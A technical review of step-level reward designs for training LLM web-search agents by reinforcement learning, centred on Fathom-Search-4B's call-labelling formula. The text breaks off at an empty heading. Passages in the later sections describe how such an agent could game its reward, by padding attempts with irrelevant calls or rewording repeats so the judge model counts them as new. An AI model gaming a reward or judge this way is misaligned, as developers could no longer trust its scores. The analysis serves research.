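# Steering tool use, exploration and checking in LLM agents with step-level rewards

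## How tool-using agents learn from rewards

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and sends requests, known as tool calls, to outside software. Agents that search the web can answer questions whose facts are spread across several pages, or are too recent or obscure for the model to have learned in training. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many questions, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Earlier agents followed hand-written prompts or imitated recorded examples (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*). An agent trained by reinforcement learning can develop search habits that nobody specified.

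Many of these rewards depend only on the final answer. A step-level reward also depends on judgements of individual tool calls, such as whether a search was new, repeated an earlier one or checked a fact the agent already had. It is meant to steer how many calls the agent makes and what it uses them for.

### The loop of reasoning, call and result

*Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an example question about the actor who won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Revenant*: who directed the 1997 film starring this actor? The agent writes some reasoning (it needs the actor's name first), then a tool call. The surrounding program then stops the model, runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model resumes, reasons about the result, and either makes another call or gives its answer. The full record of one attempt,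 including the reasoning, calls, results and final answer, is called a trajectory.

*Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) describes Fathom-Search-4B, a four-billion-parameter agent trained at Fractal AI Research. The agent has two tools. One searches the web and returns a ranked list of addresses, each with a title and a snippet. The other reads pages. The agent supplies an address and a goal, and a separate language model reads the page and returns only the evidence relevant to the goal. This keeps whole web pages out of the agent's working text, which has a fixed maximum length. Three calls are enough for the film question. One search might turn up Leonardo DiCaprio, another *Titanic*, and a query to a page about the film would give James Cameron. In training, Singh and colleagues allowed up to 32 steps per attempt.

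### Comparing attempts at the same question

A reward of 1 for a correct answer means little by itself, because some questions are easy. The algorithm needs to know whether an attempt went better than the agent usually manages on that question. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict this. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without the second network: the agent attempts each question several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. They differ because the model picks its words with some randomness. Each attempt receives an advantage:

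advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose an agent makes five attempts, the group size Singh and colleagues use, and one succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.64 for the success and 0.04 for each failure, which average 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4. The success gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2.0 and each failure gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. Some implementations, including the one in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of the squared distances by four instead of five. The success would then get about +1.79 and each failure about −0.45.

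| Successes among five attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | none |

The algorithm then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote in an attempt with a positive advantage, and lowers it for attempts with a negative one. It skips the tool results, since the agent did not write them. A clipping rule limits each update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) uses a clipping setting of 0.2, so there is no further gain from raising a good attempt's probability above 1.2 times its old value or lowering a bad attempt's probability below 0.8 times its old value.

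When all five attempts fail or all five succeed, as in the top and bottom rows of the table, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The agent then learns nothing from that question, however much computation the attempts used. This is common on hard questions. If an agent succeeds one time in ten, about 59% of its groups of five will contain no success. One GRPO variant, DAPO, discards such groups and samples others. Singh and colleagues' variant, RAPO, drops questions the agent already solves at least 90% of the time, and when a whole group fails, it swaps in an earlier successful attempt if one is stored.

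Jayadas and colleagues offer some evidence that tied groups are harmful. They trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model with each of three rewards, all computed from the final answer. The reward that gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer came last in each of three paired comparisons at equal training length. It averaged 27.1% exact matches over seven benchmarks, against 30.5% and 30.7% for two rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words. They suspect tied groups are the cause, but they did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so this remains a hypothesis.

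### Answer-only and step-level rewards

An answer-only reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, apart from a small term for correct format. Singh and colleagues' starting version, which is typical, gives 0.9 for a correct answer, as judged by a language model, and 0.1 for following the required layout. Once every attempt follows the layout, the extra term has no effect on learning. In the group above, the rewards become one 1.0 and four 0.1s, with a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.36, so the advantages are again +2.0 and −0.5. The search agent in *ModalSearcher* (November 2026) still trains on the same 0.9 and 0.1 weights, with partial credit switched off.

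A step-level reward is based on judgements of individual tool calls. The term is loose because a designer can decide separately what to measure about each call, how to combine the measurements into a number, and which tokens that number reinforces.

An attempt at the film question might contain two useful searches followed by a repeat. A judge model could label the first two calls new and the third redundant, and the designer might then deduct one third from the attempt's reward. If the algorithm applies the resulting advantage to the whole attempt, it still reinforces the redundant call whenever the attempt scores above its group's average. To discourage that call specifically, the designer has to assign a separate score to its tokens. Huang and colleagues built both kinds of reward from the same measurement, the share of the required evidence retrieved so far, and the resulting agents differed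 in accuracy.

*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) credits a step for each required fact that it is the first to support. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model's verdicts to shift the answer-based advantage of a successful attempt towards its more useful rounds, without adding anything to the reward.

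| Design | Measured for each call | Combined into | Tokens reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | A label: new, a check, or redundant | One reward per attempt, computed from counts of the labels | Everything the agent wrote in the attempt |
| Huang and colleagues, whole-attempt version | Newly retrieved share of the required evidence | A bonus added to the answer reward | Everything the agent wrote in the attempt |
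| Huang and colleagues, local version | The same | A comparison with other attempts at the same search step | The search query, on top of the usual advantage |
| Luo and colleagues | Required facts first supported at that step | A discounted sum of present and later gains, compared across steps | That step's reasoning and call, on top of the usual advantage |
| Wang, Xi and colleagues | Whether the round found new evidence and reasoned soundly | Weights that redistribute the answer-based advantage | The tokens of that round |

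### What an answer-only reward leaves out

Two attempts reach the correct answer, James Cameron, one in 3 tool calls and the other in 30, of which 27 were repeats. If the reward depends only on the answer, both attempts score 1 and get the same advantage, so the algorithm reinforces the 27 repeats along with the 3 calls that were needed.

A reward of 0 also discards information about failed attempts. An attempt that finds DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director scores 0, the same as an attempt that never searched. Zhao, Li and colleagues call the first kind of attempt a near miss. To check how much useful information such failures contain, they had an agent attempt each question eight times and counted how many of the names on the path to the answer appeared in its reasoning. On 1,939 questions the correct attempts mentioned more of those names on average than the failed ones,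 and on 487 the failed attempts mentioned more. This correlation is unsurprising, since an agent that reaches the answer will usually have passed through the intermediate names, but it does show that failed attempts differ from one another in ways that a reward of 0 doesn't record.

An answer-only reward can also reinforce searches that found nothing, because the model may remember the answer. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* that the evidence for 3,321 of 9,000 training questions was missing from the searchable collection. Their agent still answered 1,697 of those 3,321 correctly at least once.

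### Collapse into repeated calls

The most striking failure under answer-only training is that the agent starts repeating the same tool calls. Singh and colleagues describe an agent that first learns the format and basic tool use. Its number of calls then climbs steeply while its training reward and its accuracy on held-out questions both fall, until it is making "repetitive, identical tool calls". For the rise in tool use they cite *SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025), in which a Salesforce team observed it in an eight-billion-parameter agent, so the two descriptions are not fully independent. In Singh and colleagues' own experiments, the agent's responses averaged 9,000 tokens with plain GRPO, against 5,000 with RAPO, and it scored lower with GRPO on all four benchmarks in the comparison (33.8% against 39.0% on WebWalker, a test of finding information within websites).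 They attribute the extra length to redundant calls.

They diagnose reward hacking, arguing that an answer-only reward gives no incentive for efficiency or variety. The label fits poorly, because reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose, and here the training reward went down. Nguyen and colleagues instead attribute the problem to how the update is calculated. Every step of an attempt gets the same advantage. With an advantage of 2.0, a successful attempt with 30 steps adds 30 × 2.0 = 60 units of reinforcement to the batch, while one with 3 steps adds 6. They divided each attempt's advantage by its number of steps, which brings both totals to 2.0. Tool use then grew more moderately and performance improved, without any reward for intermediate steps.

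This account has gaps. Nguyen and colleagues report that long failed attempts also became more frequent, even under explicit penalties, yet extra weight on a negative advantage should make such attempts rarer. Singh and colleagues' stated training objective already averages over each attempt's length, so long attempts should not have dominated their runs in the same way. Together, the two papers do show that a change of algorithm can curb the repetition while the reward stays answer-only, so the collapse is not an inevitable result of that reward.

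*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined searches on seven benchmarks by agents trained on exact match alone, and found milder faults. For the three-billion-parameter agent, 23.36% of attempts had at least one of three defects: no search at all, a repeated query, or a malformed or empty query. Attempts with a defect ended in a correct answer 19.78% of the time, compared with 52.04% for the rest. Hard questions may explain some of that gap, since they can lead to both repeated queries and wrong answers.

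Other answer-only runs did not have this problem. One of the agents trained by Zhao, Ding and colleagues averaged two searches per question, and its searches overlapped less than before training. However, the agent was limited to four rounds of tool calls, which left little room for a collapse. In the longest runs of Jayadas and colleagues, which rewarded word overlap with the reference answer, the number of calls even fell, from 6.6 to 3.4 per question. They suspect that their limit on response length caused the drop, because attempts that reached it usually scored zero. So under answer-only training, the number of calls seems to depend on step weights and length limits that were not chosen to control it.

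### Fewer repeats, more checks

Designers of step-level rewards usually want fewer redundant calls, and some also want the agent to confirm a fact in another source before relying on it. These goals can conflict because a search made to verify a fact can look redundant. *ModalSearcher* counts two searches as a repeat when both the similarity of their queries and the overlap of their results pass set thresholds. An agent that searches again for the director of *Titanic* to find a second source could easily meet both conditions.

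Measures of new evidence also give no step-level credit for a successful check, because such a check by definition confirms something already found. Huang and colleagues give no retrieval credit for evidence the agent already holds, and Luo and colleagues credit each fact only at the step that first supports it. Both rules stop an agent from collecting credit twice for one discovery.

Penalties on the number of searches can go further and discourage checking. The penalty in *SAAS* (2026) is fairly narrow. On questions that need searching, it applies only to searches beyond the fewest that any correct attempt in the group made. But if one attempt finds the director in two searches and another makes a third to confirm the name, the third is penalised, even if the shorter attempt was right only because it happened to find an accurate source.

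Wang, Xi and colleagues chose not to grade the rounds of failed attempts. Many of those rounds, including follow-up queries for verification, were reasonable but returned nothing because the collection lacked the information or the search engine missed it. In their experiments, Singh and colleagues instead counted one cross-check per claim as useful and any further check of the same claim as redundant.

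## Labelling each tool call and turning the labels into a score

Singh and colleagues trained Fathom-Search-4B in two stages, first with the answer-only reward and then with what they call a steerable step-level reward. In the second stage, a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gives each tool call one of five labels, and a formula turns the label counts into a single reward for the whole attempt. The formula has three settings that a developer can change, and Singh and colleagues present them as controls over how much the agent uses its tools and how it divides that use between exploration and verification.

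### The five labels

The agent's two tools have separate labels. A search is either unique or redundant. A page query counts as exploration, verification or redundant.

| Label | Definition | Example from the film question |
|---|---|---|
| Unique search | A search that does not closely repeat an earlier one | "Who won Best Actor for *The Revenant*?" |
| Redundant search | A search very similar to an earlier one, with overlapping results | "*The Revenant* Best Actor winner" |
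| Exploration query | The first query to a new address | Asking an encyclopedia page on *Titanic* who directed the film |
| Verification query | A check of an earlier query at a new address, within the verification budget | Asking a film database the same question |
| Redundant query | A further check at another new address, beyond the budget | Asking a newspaper review the same question again |

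The verification budget, B_v, is the number of useful checks allowed per claim. With a budget of 1, checking the film database is legitimate, but also checking the newspaper review is excessive.

Some ordinary calls fit none of these definitions. Suppose the agent has queried the encyclopedia page for the director of *Titanic* and now queries it for the composer. All three page-query labels refer to a new address, and this address is no longer new. The call looks for information the agent lacks, so exploration seems the natural label, but a judge that sticks to "first query" might choose redundant. Such calls are probably common, because the agent never sees a whole page and has to query it again if it needs a second fact. Repeating the same query to a page also falls outside the definitions, though the intended label is obvious.

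Exploration and verification also overlap. A verification query goes to a new address, so it is always the first query to that address, and the judge has to tell exploration from verification by the query's purpose. The choice between these labels doesn't affect the reward for the first check of a claim, because both count as new, but a second check counts in the agent's favour if it is labelled exploration and against it if it is labelled redundant. The unit of the budget is also unclear. The definitions refer to checks of a "query" or a "fact", while the description of the setting refers to a budget per claim, and one page query can easily cover two claims.

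Searches have no verification label, so a search for a second source may count as redundant even if the page query that follows counts as verification. Rewording a search can also be sensible when the first wording finds nothing useful. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which describes another method for training search agents, notes that an agent may need to try several wordings before a keyword-sensitive search engine returns the right evidence. Under the Fathom definitions, a reworded search that returns much the same results is redundant. If it returns different pages, the label depends on whether the judge treats similar wording as enough or also requires overlapping results.

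The judge's prompt might settle these cases, but Singh and colleagues do not list it in the October 2025 description of the project's code repository. They list two models, two datasets, the search server and scripts for running and evaluating the agent, but no code for training or for computing the reward. An outside team could run the finished agent with these materials. To repeat the training, however, it would have to write its own judge prompt and decide the unclear cases itself.

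### From counts to a reward

The formula first reduces the labels to three quantities:

ρ = redundant calls / all calls

D_S = unique searches − redundant searches

D_Q = exploration queries + verification queries − redundant queries

The redundancy share, ρ, covers both tools together. D_S and D_Q are the net numbers of new searches and new page queries. The reward then depends on whether the final answer is correct.

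Correct answer: reward = 0.1 × format + max(1 − ρ, 0.5)

Wrong answer: reward = 0.1 × format + 0.2 × min(1, D_S / 8) + 0.2 × min(1, D_Q / 16)

Format is 1 if the attempt follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The novelty caps are C_S = 8 and C_Q = 16, and net new calls beyond a cap add nothing to the score. The three settings are these two caps and the verification budget.

For example, an attempt might make four searches, three unique and one redundant, and six page queries, four for exploration, one for verification and one redundant. Two of the ten calls are redundant, so ρ = 0.2. If the answer is correct and the layout is right, the reward is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. If the answer is wrong, D_S = 3 − 1 = 2 and D_Q = 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, so the reward is 0.1 + 0.2 × 2/8 + 0.2 × 4/16 = 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2.

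The unclear definitions can change the score. If one of the four exploration queries was a second question about a page already opened, and the judge calls it redundant, ρ rises to 0.3 and D_Q falls to 2. The correct attempt then scores 0.8 instead of 0.9, and the wrong one scores 0.175 instead of 0.2.

The two branches of the formula treat redundancy differently. In a correct attempt, the deduction depends only on the proportion of calls that are redundant, and it stops growing once that proportion reaches one half. Of the two attempts that found James Cameron, the short one now earns 1.1 and the long one, with 27 repeats in 30 calls, earns 0.6, so the agent has a reason to prefer the short one. But the long attempt would also have earned 0.6 with 15 repeats in 30 calls, so removing repeats raises its score only if fewer than half of the remaining calls are redundant.

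In a wrong attempt, each net new search adds 0.2 / 8 = 0.025 to the score and each net new page query adds 0.2 / 16 = 0.0125, up to the caps. Singh and colleagues describe the two tools as having equal weight, which is true of their maximum contributions (0.2 each), but a single search adds twice as much as a single page query. Exploration and verification queries count equally because the formula adds them together. The only difference is that verification queries have a budget, and any beyond it are labelled redundant.

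The novelty caps, C_S and C_Q, have no effect on correct attempts, so they lose their influence over how the agent searches as it gets better at a question. B_v keeps some influence because it determines which checks count towards ρ.

### Why a wrong attempt cannot outscore a correct one

Singh and colleagues chose weights of 0.2 so that a wrong attempt could not outscore a correct one through credit for tool use. A wrong attempt earns at most 0.1 for format and 0.2 for each of the two tools, or 0.5 in total. A correct attempt earns at least 0.5 even with no credit for format, because of the minimum in its branch of the formula. The two can tie if the correct attempt breaks the required layout and the wrong one reaches both caps. If both follow the layout, the correct one leads by at least 0.1. With weights of 0.3, a wrong attempt could earn 0.7 and beat a correct one that earned 0.6.

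The published formula has no matching minimum for wrong attempts, so D_S and D_Q can fall below zero and reduce the reward. An agent that makes one new search, repeats it 31 times and gives a wrong answer has D_S = −30, which contributes 0.2 × −30/8 = −0.75. If its format is correct, its reward is −0.65. Redundant calls can therefore reduce the reward far more in a failed attempt than in a successful one, where the deduction is never more than 0.5. The training code may cut off negative values.

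The guarantee applies to rewards, but the algorithm learns from advantages, which depend on the rest of the group. The step-level reward also breaks the ties left by an answer-only reward when all five attempts fail. The table below applies this reward to five wrong attempts with correct format, using the ordinary GRPO calculation. In the last column, an earlier successful attempt with a reward of 0.9 replaces the one with two new searches and two new pages, to imitate how RAPO reuses stored successes.

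| Calls in the wrong attempt | D_S | D_Q | Reward | Advantage, all five wrong | Advantage with a stored success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new search, three repeats | −2 | 0 | 0.05 | −1.22 | −0.88 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.73 | −0.72 |
| Two new searches, two new pages | 2 | 2 | 0.175 | 0 | (replaced; the success gets +1.89) |
| The ten calls of the worked example | 2 | 4 | 0.20 | +0.24 | −0.39 |
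| Six new searches, eight new pages | 6 | 8 | 0.35 | +1.71 | +0.10 |

In the all-wrong group, the attempt with the most new calls gets an advantage of +1.71, almost as much as a lone success would get under the answer-only reward. The gap in rewards is small, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. With the stored success in the group, the same attempt gets only +0.10. So the credit for exploration should matter most on questions the agent has never answered correctly, where RAPO has no stored success to add to the group. RAPO also rescales advantages across a batch of questions, so the advantages in training would differ from those in the table.

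### Whether to pay for failed attempts

Designers disagree about whether an attempt that ends in a wrong answer should receive any reward for its searches. *LexiHorizon* gives a bonus for tool calls only when the answer receives some reward, because an unconditional bonus could encourage redundant searches. The bonus depends on the number of calls, not their purpose. In the worked example, the ten calls would add 0.045 to the 0.9 for a correct answer and nothing to the score for a wrong one. A separate penalty applies to repetitive attempts.

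*DR-MMSearchAgent* (2026), which covers agents that search with images as well as text, is closer to Fathom. Its reward discourages unnecessary calls when the answer is correct and favours more calls when it is wrong, on the hypothesis that the agent failed for lack of evidence. It also counts calls without judging their content.

The choice between the two rules depends on what the agent should learn from questions it cannot yet answer. Under *LexiHorizon*'s rule, wrong attempts in a group all get the same score unless some are malformed or repetitive, so the agent learns little from the hardest questions. Under the Fathom rule, the agent does learn from them, but it learns to make calls that the judge will label as new, whether or not they bring it closer to the answer. For instance, an exploration query gets credit for going to a new address, even if the page is irrelevant.

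### Training the agent

Singh and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B, an open model. In stage one, they trained it for ten passes over DuetQA, a set of 4,988 questions that they generated with several cooperating models and designed to be unanswerable without live web search. The workshop paper *Fathom-Search-4B* adds that the facts date from after 2024 and come from a wider range of sources than Wikipedia. This stage used the answer-only reward and let the agent write up to 8,192 tokens per step.

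Stage two introduced the step-level reward and ran for two more passes, over 5,077 questions. The questions came from DuetQA, from a collection of mathematics problems and from MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. Singh and colleagues kept only the MuSiQue questions with at least three links. They also filtered the whole pool against the stage-one agent, presumably to remove questions it could already answer. This makes failed groups more likely, and those are where credit for exploration has the most influence.

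Two passes with five attempts per question come to about 50,000 attempts if RAPO drops no questions, and GPT-4.1 had to label the tool calls in all of them. GPT-4.1-mini read web pages for the agent in both training and testing. The training ran on one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

This reward is an odd match for the mathematics problems. Many such problems need no web search, yet the formula as written gives a wrong answer up to 0.4 for new searches and newly opened pages. Singh and colleagues do not describe a separate rule for these problems.

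### Accuracy and length

To isolate the effect of the reward, Singh and colleagues ran stage two twice from the same stage-one agent, once with each reward, and used RAPO both times. They tested the resulting agents on WebWalker, SimpleQA, FRAMES and Seal0. SimpleQA has short factual questions, FRAMES has questions that require combining facts from several documents, and Seal0 has questions for which web searches tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers.

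| | After stage one | Stage two, answer-only reward | Stage two, step-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88.1% | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| FRAMES | 57.2% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| WebWalker | 39.0% | 43.2% | 50.0% |
| Seal0 | 19.8% | 21.6% | 22.5% |
| Mean of the four | 51.0% | 52.8% | 56.8% |
| Average tokens | 5,000 | 5,500 | 14,500 |

The step-level reward did better on all four benchmarks, by 4.0 points on average. The gains on FRAMES and WebWalker were substantial, at 6.6 and 6.8 points. The gain on Seal0, from 21.6% to 22.5%, was only one more correct answer, 25 instead of 24 out of 111 questions.

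Most of the agent's improvement came from the earlier stage. The untrained Qwen3-4B averaged about 30% on the same four benchmarks when it had a search tool, and answer-only training in stage one raised that to 51%. Training with the step-level reward then raised the average four points more than further answer-only training did.

The agent's scores also rose between the two stages on tests outside web search, from 60% to 70% on AIME-25 (competition mathematics problems) and from 55.6% to 60.1% on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The reward may have contributed little to these gains, since stage two also added mathematics problems to the training data, and Singh and colleagues report no scores on these tests for the answer-only run.

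The improvement in search came with much longer attempts, averaging 14,500 tokens compared with 5,500. The labels may have taught the agent to search better, or the reward may simply have made it search for longer, which may find more answers on hard questions. Singh and colleagues did not include a third run to separate these explanations. Such a run could have used a reward that encouraged a similar number of calls without judging their content, much as *LexiHorizon*'s bonus does.

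Singh and colleagues' stage-one comparison gives some indirect evidence that longer responses alone are not enough to raise scores. Responses were longer under plain GRPO than under RAPO, which they attribute to redundant calls, but the average score was lower, at 47.8% against 51.0%. So the content of the additional calls probably matters. However, the two runs used different algorithms, and the comparison did not test varied additional calls that no judge had rewarded.

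RAPO may also have held back the answer-only run in stage two. The run's responses stopped growing before they reached 6,000 tokens, which Singh and colleagues attribute to RAPO. They think that bringing back earlier successes keeps the agent's responses short, as they were in those successes. The comparison therefore shows that the step-level reward overcame a limit in RAPO. An answer-only reward might have scored above 52.8% with an algorithm that let responses grow longer.

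### Counting unique and redundant calls

Singh and colleagues also plotted the numbers of unique and redundant tool calls over stage two, because token counts do not show what the agent did with the extra tokens. They interpret the plot as controlled growth, in which the agent's responses get longer without filling up with redundant calls. The plot is more direct evidence of whether the reward worked as intended than the accuracy scores are, because the labels were meant to change the kind of calls the agent makes.

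The plot covers only the run with the step-level reward, so it doesn't show how many redundant calls the answer-only reward would have produced from the same starting point. The agent had already been through stage one with RAPO, so redundancy might have stayed low under either reward. The counts also presumably come from the same GPT-4.1 labels that determined the reward. If the agent had learned to reword repeated searches so that GPT-4.1 labelled them as new, the plot would look just as good.

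The length of the useful attempts is also a little uncertain. The full paper claims that training reliably extends tool use beyond 20 calls when a question needs it, while the workshop paper, *Fathom-Search-4B*, says more than 10.

### The settings nobody varied

The word "steerable" is a claim about what happens when a developer changes the settings, but Singh and colleagues report results for only one combination, with C_S at 8, C_Q at 16 and B_v at 1. They describe this steerability in the abstract as "explicit control over search trajectory breadth, depth, and horizon", and they kept that wording in the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

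The case that these settings control the agent's behaviour therefore rests on the formula. Raising C_S from 8 to 16 lets a failed attempt earn credit for up to 16 net new searches, but it also halves the credit for each search below the old cap, from 0.025 to 0.0125. An agent that rarely makes more than four searches would then have less incentive to search than before. The net effect depends on how the agent behaves when the change is made. The effect of the verification budget is just as hard to predict from the formula, because a higher B_v lets more checks earn credit but doesn't make them worth more than opening any other new page.

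A sweep could settle this by repeating stage two from the same stage-one agent, first with C_S at, say, 4, 8 and 16, then with B_v at 0, 1 and 3. If the number of searches rose with C_S and the number of checks rose with B_v, the description of the settings would be justified. Each new value would require roughly another 50,000 attempts with labels from GPT-4.1, which would be expensive. But comparing even two values would reveal more about steering than the comparison with the answer-only reward, which tests whether the step-level reward helps at all.

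Singh and colleagues also report no repeated runs. Reinforcement learning can give noticeably different agents from the same recipe, because the attempts are random and each update changes the attempts that follow. With one run per reward, we cannot tell how much of the 4.0-point difference would reappear in a second run. This is a common weakness in research on search agents. Jayadas and colleagues point out that the comparison of rewards for an earlier agent, R1-Searcher, was a side experiment with a single random seed, and that none of the main earlier recipes changed the form of the reward while holding everything else fixed. Singh and colleagues at least kept the algorithm and the starting agent the same. Outsiders cannot easily add the missing runs, because the repository does not list the agent from the answer-only run. It lists only the finished search agent and a separate model that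 writes reports from its findings.

They also did not compare GPT-4.1's labels with those of human readers. In a correct attempt with ten calls, labelling one new call as redundant, or the reverse, changes the reward by 0.1 as long as the share of redundant calls stays at or below one half. In an attempt with three calls, the same error can change the reward by 1/3. A comparison on a few hundred calls would have shown how often GPT-4.1 makes this error and whether it tends to label legitimate checks as redundant.

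## How a reward sets the number of tool calls

Singh and colleagues did not vary the settings of their reward, but we can calculate from its formula how much one more tool call earns, and therefore whether the reward pushes the agent towards more calls or fewer. Other designers have tied the reward directly to the number of calls, some to increase calls and some to reduce them.

### What one more call earns

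In an attempt that ends in a wrong answer, a redundant search subtracts 0.025 and a redundant page query subtracts 0.0125, the same amounts that new ones add. Reaching both novelty caps takes at least 24 calls, which fits within the limit of 32 steps per attempt. New calls beyond a cap earn nothing themselves, but they offset redundant ones, so an attempt with 12 new searches can include four redundant searches and still get full credit.

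In a correct attempt, the effect of one more call depends on how many calls the agent has already made. Suppose it has made T calls, of which R are redundant. As long as redundant calls make up less than half of the total:

change from a new call = +R / (T × (T + 1))

change from a redundant call = −(T − R) / (T × (T + 1))

If none of the calls are redundant, R is zero and another new call doesn't change the reward. An attempt with one call and an attempt with 30 calls both earn 1.1, so the formula discourages repetition but not length. It also discourages repetition less as the attempt goes on. The first repeat lowers the reward by 0.33 after two new calls, 0.09 after ten and 0.03 after 30.

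So a call that the judge model labels as new never lowers the reward, whether the answer is right or wrong. The agent can't know the outcome while searching, so the relevant figure is the average over both cases. If it answers a question correctly half the time, one more new search earns 0.0125 on average, even if the search has no effect on the answer. A correct attempt earns about 0.9 more than a typical wrong one, so the extra search is worth as much as a 1.4 percentage point increase in the chance of success. The formula sets no stopping point, so the agent has to stop only when it reaches the step limit or runs out of room in its context window. This may help to explain the much longer attempts that Singh and colleagues saw with this reward.

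### Hiding repeats among new calls

The penalty on a correct attempt depends on the share of its calls that are redundant, so the agent can reduce the penalty by adding non-redundant calls. In the worked example, a correct attempt with two redundant calls out of ten earned 0.9. Suppose the agent also looks up the composer of *Titanic*, the film's budget, its running time and seven other facts that the question doesn't require. If the judge labels all ten added calls as new, the redundant share falls from 2/10 to 2/20 and the reward rises to 1.0. Ten more such calls would raise it to 1.03.

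The agent would have earned 1.1 with only eight calls if it had left out the two repeats, so padding is the worse strategy. But an agent that has already made the repeats can still pad. Padding adds even more to the reward when the answer is wrong. If the ten extra calls are six searches and four page queries, the reward rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

When more than half of the calls in a correct attempt are redundant, the penalty is at its limit, so padding the attempt with new calls may earn nothing. The attempt with 27 repeats among 30 calls would need 25 more calls, all new, to raise its reward. An agent that repeats itself this heavily therefore gets almost no guidance from small improvements.

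### A bonus for effort when the answer earns credit

*LexiHorizon* rewards the number of calls directly:

bonus = min(0.005 × calls, 0.15) × answer reward

The answer reward is 0.9 for a fully correct answer, with lower grades of 0.675, 0.45, 0.225 and 0. Each call adds a bonus of 0.0045 to a fully correct attempt, up to 0.135 at 30 calls. The bonus can't lift a worse answer above a better one. For example, an answer in the second-highest grade earns at most 0.776 with the full bonus, below the 0.9 for a fully correct answer with no calls.

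The repetition penalty is 0.05 for each detected repetition, up to 0.5, so one repetition cancels the bonus from 11 calls. The paper calls these "content repetitions" but doesn't explain how they are detected, so they may be repeated passages of text rather than repeated searches.

The bonus is small compared with the answer reward, and its effect depends on the other attempts in the group. *LexiHorizon* uses groups of 16 and divides by the group's standard deviation to calculate advantages. Suppose eight attempts fail, four succeed with 5 calls and four succeed with 20. The successes earn 0.9225 and 0.99, which give advantages of +0.93 and +1.07, so the extra calls make little difference. If all 16 succeed, half with 5 calls and half with 20, the same rewards give advantages of −1 and +1. The algorithm then discourages the short attempts as strongly as it would discourage failures in a group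 where half the attempts fail. The bonus therefore encourages extra searches most strongly on questions the agent already answers correctly every time, where they are least likely to help.

*LexiHorizon* reports ablations, which retrain the agent with one component changed. They vary the maximum length of the agent's working text (64,000 or 128,000 tokens) and the use of a context window that keeps only the five most recent tool results in full. Every run includes the bonus, so we cannot tell what it contributed. A run with the 0.005 bonus set to zero would have shown this.

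The ablations show how much the number of calls depends on things other than the reward. Without the window, the agent averaged 29.5 calls per attempt and scored 49.6% on XBench, a test of web research. With the window, it averaged 54.9 calls and scored 59.8%. Both agents trained with the same bonus, which stops at 30 calls, so it did not directly reward the increase from 30 to 55. The likelier explanation is that old search results no longer crowded the text. With the 64,000-token limit, tool use fell sharply during training, and only 67% of attempts produced a valid answer.

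### A target number of calls

In *DR-MMSearchAgent*, the reward for tool use rises towards a target number of calls and falls again beyond it:

tool reward = 0.1 × exp(−(calls − μ)² / (2σ²))

Here μ is the target and σ sets how quickly the reward falls away from it. Correct attempts have a lower target and a wider curve, and wrong attempts have a higher target and a narrower one. A correct answer adds 0.7 and correct format adds 0.2. With μ = 4 and σ = 1.2, one of the settings in the paper, the tool reward is:

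| Calls | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reward | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.004 | under 0.001 |

This limits length, which the Fathom formula does not do. The fifth call lowers the reward by 0.029 and the sixth by another 0.046. But the curve is almost flat far from the target, so an agent that makes 12 calls gains almost nothing by cutting back to nine.

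The training program chooses between the two targets after grading the answer, so the agent can't know during an attempt which one will apply. It can only learn which target usually applies to each kind of question. The low target applies to most attempts at the kinds of question the agent usually gets right, and the high target to most attempts at the kinds it usually gets wrong. If the agent learns to tell these questions apart, it can adjust its effort to their difficulty.

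The paper is one of the few to test directly whether a setting controls the amount of tool use. With a target of μ = 4, the agent averaged 9 turns and answered 66.8% of questions correctly on FVQA-test, a set of questions about images. With μ = 3, it averaged fewer turns, as intended (7), and scored 65.2%. However, the design has two targets, and the paper lists only one per run without saying which. An average of 9 turns is also far above a target of 4, so either turns include more than tool calls or the agent was mostly outside the range where the reward has any effect.

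A third run, apparently with the target reward switched off, averaged 10 turns and scored 63.4%. In another comparison, an agent that also lacked a component for condensing search results got the same score, so the target reward may not explain the whole difference. With the other components unchanged, adding the target reward raised accuracy by 1.1 points in one comparison and 1.5 in another.

### Paying for calls early in training

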